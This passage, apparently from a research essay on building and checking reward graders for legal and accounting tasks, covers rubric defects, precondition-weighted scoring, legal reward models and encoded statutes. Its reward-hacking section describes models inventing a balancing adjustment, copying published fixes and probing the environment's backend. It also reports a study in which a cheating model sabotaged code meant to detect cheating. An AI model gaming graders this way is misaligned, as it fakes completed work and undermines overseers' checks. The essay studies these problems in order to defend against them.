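The corrections helped the trained model more, probably because a broken criterion was more often the only one it failed. Suppose a task requires meeting ten sound criteria and one impossible one. Without the impossible criterion, a model that meets each sound criterion 80% of the time would pass about 11% of its attempts, and one that meets each 90% of the time would pass about 35%. With it, both score zero, so defects in a test understate pass rates by more as models improve.

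Surge AI sells the kind of tasks that produced the gain, so it benefits from a correction that makes the gain larger. One of the auditing models, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also the judge in training and the test. The audit doesn't show whether the broken criteria concerned unusual cases.

Simple checks can find some defects before training. In SWE-bench Verified, a programming test with 500 tasks, Mehta and Chen excluded two tasks that a submission could pass without changing anything and three whose reference solution failed validation. A builder can run the same checks on an accounting task by confirming that the untouched files fail and the expert's answer passes. But if the expert made the same mistake as the rubric and posted the invoice to March, the faulty rubric will pass both checks.

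The software around a task can be faulty too. Before the training runs described earlier, Mercor read through an untrained model's attempts to find failures the model hadn't caused. Some Python packages were missing. The PowerPoint tool returned an empty result every time, even when it had worked, and the PDF reader jumbled tables with several columns. Repairing these problems and adding a few aids, such as a reminder to finish before running out of room, raised the mean reward from 22.74% to 28.69% without any training. Mercor considers this roughly equal to the gain from one pass through the training tasks with the unrepaired software.

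Mercor found a grading fault during a trial run in which a model practised repeatedly on 32 tasks. The model had much more trouble learning tasks whose grader compared files before and after the attempt than tasks whose grader looked only at the final response. The comparison tool was extracting the files' contents badly, and the tasks became learnable after Mercor replaced it. A fault that affects many tasks shows up in a trial like this, but one that affects only closed-month invoices would probably go unnoticed, because a sample of 32 might include no tasks with such invoices.

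### High reward without the work

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the intended work. For example, a grader for a bank reconciliation might check only that two balances match. A model could pass by inventing a $430 adjustment instead of finding the missing payment.

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task. One researcher gave the examples of a model searching for a published solution, or looking at later versions of a program that already fix the bug. A founder said that making a grader robust takes many rounds of revision. Preventing reward hacking remained a top priority even though models had become less prone to cheating over the previous year.

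A pass rate of zero is also a warning sign. One founder pointed out that such a task may be impossible, unless another expert has solved it without help. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. Like CrossEnv's filter, this rule would remove valid exceptions, so an independent solution is a better test for those.

Mehta and Chen describe several defences. Their judges grade only the final answer or the final state of the files, and the judge for requests with many requirements is instructed not to treat a response's own claims as evidence. In the office tasks, an attempt to reach the environment's backend receives −0.25. In the chart tasks, an answer that gives two alternative values scores zero. A rule against hedging makes sense for reading a chart but would be harmful in a disputed legal case, where the right answer may be that a court could decide either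 way.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model that had learned reward hacking on programming tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by sabotaging code meant to detect cheating. They had first trained the model on documents describing the cheats, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does. Telling the model during training that the cheats were acceptable largely prevented the other misbehavior. This suggests that a model that honestly follows a faulty invoice rubric may not start misbehaving elsewhere, although it would still learn the wrong procedure.

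### Criteria that depend on one another

Most rubrics add up their criteria independently, so an answer can earn marks for explaining a conclusion that is wrong. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, reduce the marks for a criterion when its preconditions fail. Their adjusted score for criterion i is

q_i = p_i × Π [q_j + (1 − q_j)λ_ji],

where p_i is the judge's score for the criterion by itself, the product runs over its preconditions j, and λ_ji is the share of credit that remains if a precondition fails. This share is 0.6 for a weak precondition, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion doesn't apply at all without it.

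Suppose the criterion "explains how to handle the late invoice" depends strongly on "recognises that March has closed". If the judge scores the explanation 0.9 but the recognition only 0.1, the explanation counts for 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25.

The researchers trained two small models with GRPO, changing only how they combined the criteria. These are the scores on PLawBench, a test of legal reasoning about cases.

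| Scoring during training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria added independently | 68.4 | 69.5 |
| No credit if a precondition fails | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Reduced credit if a precondition fails | 75.2 | 76.9 |

The strict version did worst, probably because one mistake by the judge about a precondition removed credit the answer deserved. The gain from reduced credit was still about six points when Google's Gemini graded the legal answers.

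Rewriting the rubric alone can give part of the benefit. When Lv and colleagues wrote the preconditions into the text of each criterion and added up the criterion scores as usual, the average score on three tests, in law, medicine and writing, rose from 66.5 to 70.2. The full method raised it to 73.3.

This approach suits legal questions where one conclusion depends on another, as in the insurance case. It can't supply a criterion that the rubric's author forgot. In the March example, it could cancel the marks for posting if the rubric included the precondition that the month is open, but someone would still have to think of that precondition and write the criterion that rewards sending the invoice to the controller.

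### Models that grade legal answers

Another remedy is a better grader. A reward model scores answers for training. Huang and colleagues tested how well such models could pick the better of two legal answers. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate at 86.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. These pairs were easier than disputed cases because the benchmark includes only pairs with a clear difference in score where a human agreed with the automatic choice.

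A reference answer raised Claude's accuracy to 91.8% and raised a much smaller model, Qwen3-14B, from 77.8% to 86.1%. It helped Claude much more on decisions, such as predicting a court's sentence (from 87.5% to 96.1%), than on legal analysis (from 87.0% to 89.0%). A reference answer helps with a rare case only if its author noticed the exception.

Having the grader write its own rubric first didn't reliably help. Claude's accuracy fell slightly, and Kimi K2.5's fell from 80.7% to 71.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest such rubrics stay generic, with criteria like clarity and completeness. Generic criteria are especially unlikely to cover an exception.

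In *LEXREWARD*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained separate reward models for three aspects of Chinese legal answers: style, legal elements (the parties, facts, statutes and decision) and the chain of reasoning. After supervised fine-tuning, they used each reward model to train Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning.

| Aspect | After fine-tuning | Rule-based reward | Learned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
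| Style (out of 10) | 7.32 | 8.43 | 8.54 |
| Legal elements (%) | 60.6 | 60.9 | 66.7 |
| Chain of reasoning (%) | 56.0 | 55.3 | 56.4 |

The reward model for legal elements helped substantially with concrete questions, including the length of a sentence and financial calculations, while the reward model for reasoning added only 0.4 points. Reward models can therefore already help when an answer has to name the right statute or outcome, at least in the kinds of criminal and civil cases tested. Their value for complicated arguments is less certain, and Cai and colleagues don't report results for unusual cases separately.

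The style reward can also reward wrong answers. It measures how closely an answer's vocabulary, sentence lengths and phrases match those of real judgments, so an answer that applies the wrong law could still score well.

### Statutes as graders

For some areas of law, a program can calculate the answer. Catala, a programming language designed for legislation, represents a general rule and its exceptions. If one exception applies, its result replaces the general rule's. If two apply, the program reports a conflict, and if neither the rule nor an exception applies, it reports a gap.

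Under the British VAT rules described earlier, such a program would return 0% for a chocolate-covered cake, even if no task author had thought of one. But someone would have to specify whether a Jaffa Cake counts as a cake. A reported conflict or gap is useful because it identifies cases where a grader shouldn't reward a confident answer.

Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *CLOSING THE LOOP*, propose using checks on encoded law as a reward for training models that translate legislation into code. One of their examples is German legal deadlines. A one-month period triggered by an event on 31 January 2027 ends on 28 February, because February has no 31st. Since 28 February is a Sunday, a deadline for performance moves to Monday, 1 March. A program can apply both rules as reliably as it handles an ordinary date, and it can generate thousands of such cases.

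Encoded law can check deadlines, tax calculations, eligibility rules and references between statutes. For questions of judgement, it can check only the structure of the argument. For example, American courts consider five factors when deciding whether an activity affects interstate commerce enough for Congress to regulate it. A program can check that an answer discusses all five in the right order, but not whether the activity is "economic in nature".

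Heydari and Leowald argue that a model can't game a reward from a sound checker, because the checker never rewards an answer it can't certify. That guarantee covers only the rules as encoded, and they acknowledge that the code may contain the wrong rule. In one experiment they cite, GPT-4.1 produced valid Catala syntax 88.8% of the time when translating French tax law, but valid code can still leave out an exception. Heydari and Leowald haven't yet tested the system against other legal AI.

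Comparing independent programs can expose omissions. According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), a version of the French family benefits rules written in Catala matched the official simulator and revealed a missing rule in OpenFisca, another program that calculates benefits. Heydari and Leowald instead place the error in the benefits agency's own software, but in both accounts a working program had left out part of the law. Changes in the law can also cause errors, because many encodings cover only one or a few tax years, and a transitional case may need an older version of the rule.

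*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) weighs the high initial cost of encoding a statute against the continuing cost of computing and errors when a model works without the code. The initial cost is easier to justify if one encoding serves many tasks. *OpenExempt* (2026) notes that SARA, an early set of tax questions with encoded statutes, contains only a few hundred cases because people had to write each scenario by hand. OpenExempt generates its tasks on demand instead.

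### Fewer checked tasks or more unchecked ones

Checking tasks reduces the number a developer can afford, but by less than the purchase price suggests, because the developer also pays for computing. Suppose an unchecked task costs $500, and paying a second expert to solve it independently costs another $500. Mechanize estimates that computing costs $2,400 per task, which brings the total to $2,900 for an unchecked task and $3,400 for a checked one. A budget of $1 million therefore pays for about 345 unchecked tasks or 294 checked ones. Barber and Denain also suggest that cheap, poor tasks may waste the computing spent on them.

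If each faulty task cancels the effect of one sound task, N tasks with error rate e have the same effect as N(1 − 2e) sound tasks. The error rates in this table are invented.

| Kind of task | Error rate, unchecked | Worth of 345 unchecked tasks | Error rate, checked | Worth of 294 checked tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 3% | 324 | 1% | 288 |
| Exceptional | 30% | 138 | 10% | 235 |

With these figures, it makes sense to check every exceptional task and only a sample of the routine ones. The best policy would change if checking caught few errors, or if a faulty grader did more harm than a sound grader did good.

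Two experiments give some idea of how much grader errors matter, although neither compares checked and unchecked tasks on the same budget. Huang and colleagues had a small model write four answers to each legal question, then had ten graders of differing accuracy each choose the best one. With Claude Opus 4.5, which was 85% accurate on their benchmark, the average score rose from 51.0 to 54.3. With the least accurate grader, at 67%, it was 50.9, so selection did not help. The experiment involved no training, and each of its two tests had only 50 questions.

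Lv and colleagues trained a model with a deliberately faulty grader by randomly linking criteria to the wrong preconditions. The model scored 55.8 on a medical test, compared with 56.7 without preconditions and 62.9 with the correct ones. The random errors mainly removed the benefit of using preconditions. A template that makes the same mistake on every closed-month invoice could do more damage, because its errors all push the model in the same direction.

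A second expert helps only if they make different mistakes from the first. A founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. A researcher worried that contractors might use language models. If both experts ask the same model about the March invoice, they may agree on the usual procedure and both miss that the month is closed.
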